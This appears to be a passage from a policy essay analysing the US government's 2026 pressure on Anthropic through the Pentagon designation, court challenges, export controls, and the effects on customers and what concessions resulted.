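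A closer precedent for a public label is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), which Judge Lin also used. Wisconsin let officials post the names of people who drank too much and forbade anyone to sell them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that people were entitled to notice and a hearing before being named. The D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". But the court found only procedural errors and left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, so any customers who had left because of the label had no new reason to return.

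The government weakened its legal position by reaching firms that the restriction did not bind. Courts examine the government's actions less closely when it acts as an employer or a buyer than when it regulates the public. The Department's lawyers wanted that more lenient standard, but conceded at the hearing that it does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts. Judge Lin refused to apply it, mainly because Hegseth had tried to stop private companies from dealing with each other. She added that the government would have lost under either standard.

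These limits also take effect late. The NRA waited six years for its Supreme Court victory, and in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages. Anthropic got its injunction very quickly, in less than a month, but customers had already paused deals by then. An official who keeps quiet in public and follows the statute's procedures will also be much harder to stop than Hegseth was, even if the motive is the same.

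### Hedges, substitutes and stray damage

If the government uses this power repeatedly, some of it should weaken and the rest should grow. After one scare, more customers will keep a second AI vendor ready. If the government then orders a vendor to shut down a model, as it did in June, those customers lose less, so they have less reason to complain to the vendor or to Washington. But a customer with a tested backup can also leave a designated vendor in an afternoon, which makes the vendor easier for the government to threaten.

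Better substitutes also make each vendor less important as a chokepoint and its customers easier to scare off. The vendor can prepare too, by relying less on military revenue, spreading its computing across more suppliers and saving cash. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares in October. A company with that much money can outlast a threat to a few billion dollars of sales, as long as its suppliers stay.

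Officials also cannot control which firms the side effects reach. Four trade associations, among them TechNet (2026), argued to the D.C. Circuit that the government's ambiguous and contradictory actions were harming the wider technology sector and imposing heavy compliance costs unrelated to the dispute. The associations have an interest in making this argument because they represent companies that want to avoid such costs, but some of the costs did fall on the Department's own suppliers.

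Officials also cannot easily undo the damage if they change their minds. By mid-April the White House was discussing joint work with Anthropic on Mythos, but customers who had paused in March could not know how long the improved relations would last. Countries that leave the FATF's grey list recover only part of their lost inflows, and a vendor's customers may also be slow to return.

### What did the pressure win?

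The record does not show Anthropic giving up anything important when the threat was greatest, which suggests that the government did not gain great power over it through other firms.

| Period | Pressure on Anthropic | What Anthropic gave up | What stayed in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 to 23 February 2026 | Possible loss of military business | Most of its limits on military use | Its two remaining bans |
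| 24 February to 26 March | The ultimatum, both posts and the designations | Neither ban | Both bans and the legality of the restrictions |
| 12 to 30 June | Export controls backed by civil and criminal penalties | Commitments on security risks, model releases and reporting | Whether the controls had been justified |
| Since 25 September | The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld | Nothing known | Both bans and the designation |

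Anthropic made its largest concessions to the Pentagon in ordinary bargaining. By January its terms for the Department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and in the talks it agreed to drop most of the remaining limits. According to Under Secretary Michael, its leaders also suggested in December that the Department could call to request an exception to one of the two bans during an operation. Michael saw this as a demand for an approval role, but it can equally be read as an offer to relax the ban. The suggestion came more than two months before Hegseth threatened a designation.

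After the threat, Anthropic kept both bans. It said in a statement that weekend that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position (Anthropic). The two sides kept exchanging drafts until at least 4 March, so they may have been considering a further compromise, but they never signed one. The government's dependence on Claude may have encouraged Anthropic to wait. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes, Anthropic pointed out in court that the Department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

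In June the government got an agreement in 18 days. This time the order applied to Anthropic directly, and disobeying it could have meant prosecution, so officials did not need nervous customers to put pressure on the company. Some of the pressure continued after the models became available again because, DW reports, Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

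The government's demands in June and February were very different, so the outcomes don't show that binding orders work where spillover fails. In June the government asked for security testing, cooperation and reports of misuse, most of which a company that advertises its caution could accept without embarrassment. In February it asked Anthropic to abandon two public commitments. Anthropic might have refused that demand under an export order as well, and might have accepted the June terms without one. The comparison still counts against the strongest claims about spillover, because Anthropic conceded neither of the two points at issue despite a forecast loss of billions.

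### Does unclear scope help the government?

Officials have some good reasons to leave a restriction vague. Anthropic could not tell how many customers would leave, so it had to take the worst case seriously. Contractors policed themselves at their own expense, so the Department did not have to investigate anyone. Vagueness also left officials free to retreat. The government's lawyers told Judge Lin that the commercial ban had no legal basis, but Hegseth never withdrew it. While it stood, he benefited from the threat without having to defend it.

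The argument that vagueness wastes authority rests on later events. Judge Lin blocked the broad ban after 27 days, but the narrower designation under the 2018 law survived. That designation already achieves the stated purpose of keeping Claude out of the Department's systems. Thayer's argument about the suppliers of critical systems does not require a supermarket, or even a contractor's marketing department, to stop using Claude.

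Vagueness may also make later restrictions less effective. If firms cannot tell a serious security warning from a contract dispute, some will overreact to both and others will learn to ignore both. Ignoring them would be worse for the government if it found real sabotage in a supplier's software. A clear statement on 27 February that the restriction covered only work for the Department would have avoided much of this harm. The government would also have given up about four weeks of additional pressure, but that pressure did not make Anthropic drop either ban.

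That judgement changes if the pressure was meant for other vendors. One company's refusal would then matter little to the government compared with ten others never asking for limits. The government's lawyers have not defended the posts on that ground, and could hardly do so without conceding much of Judge Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic.
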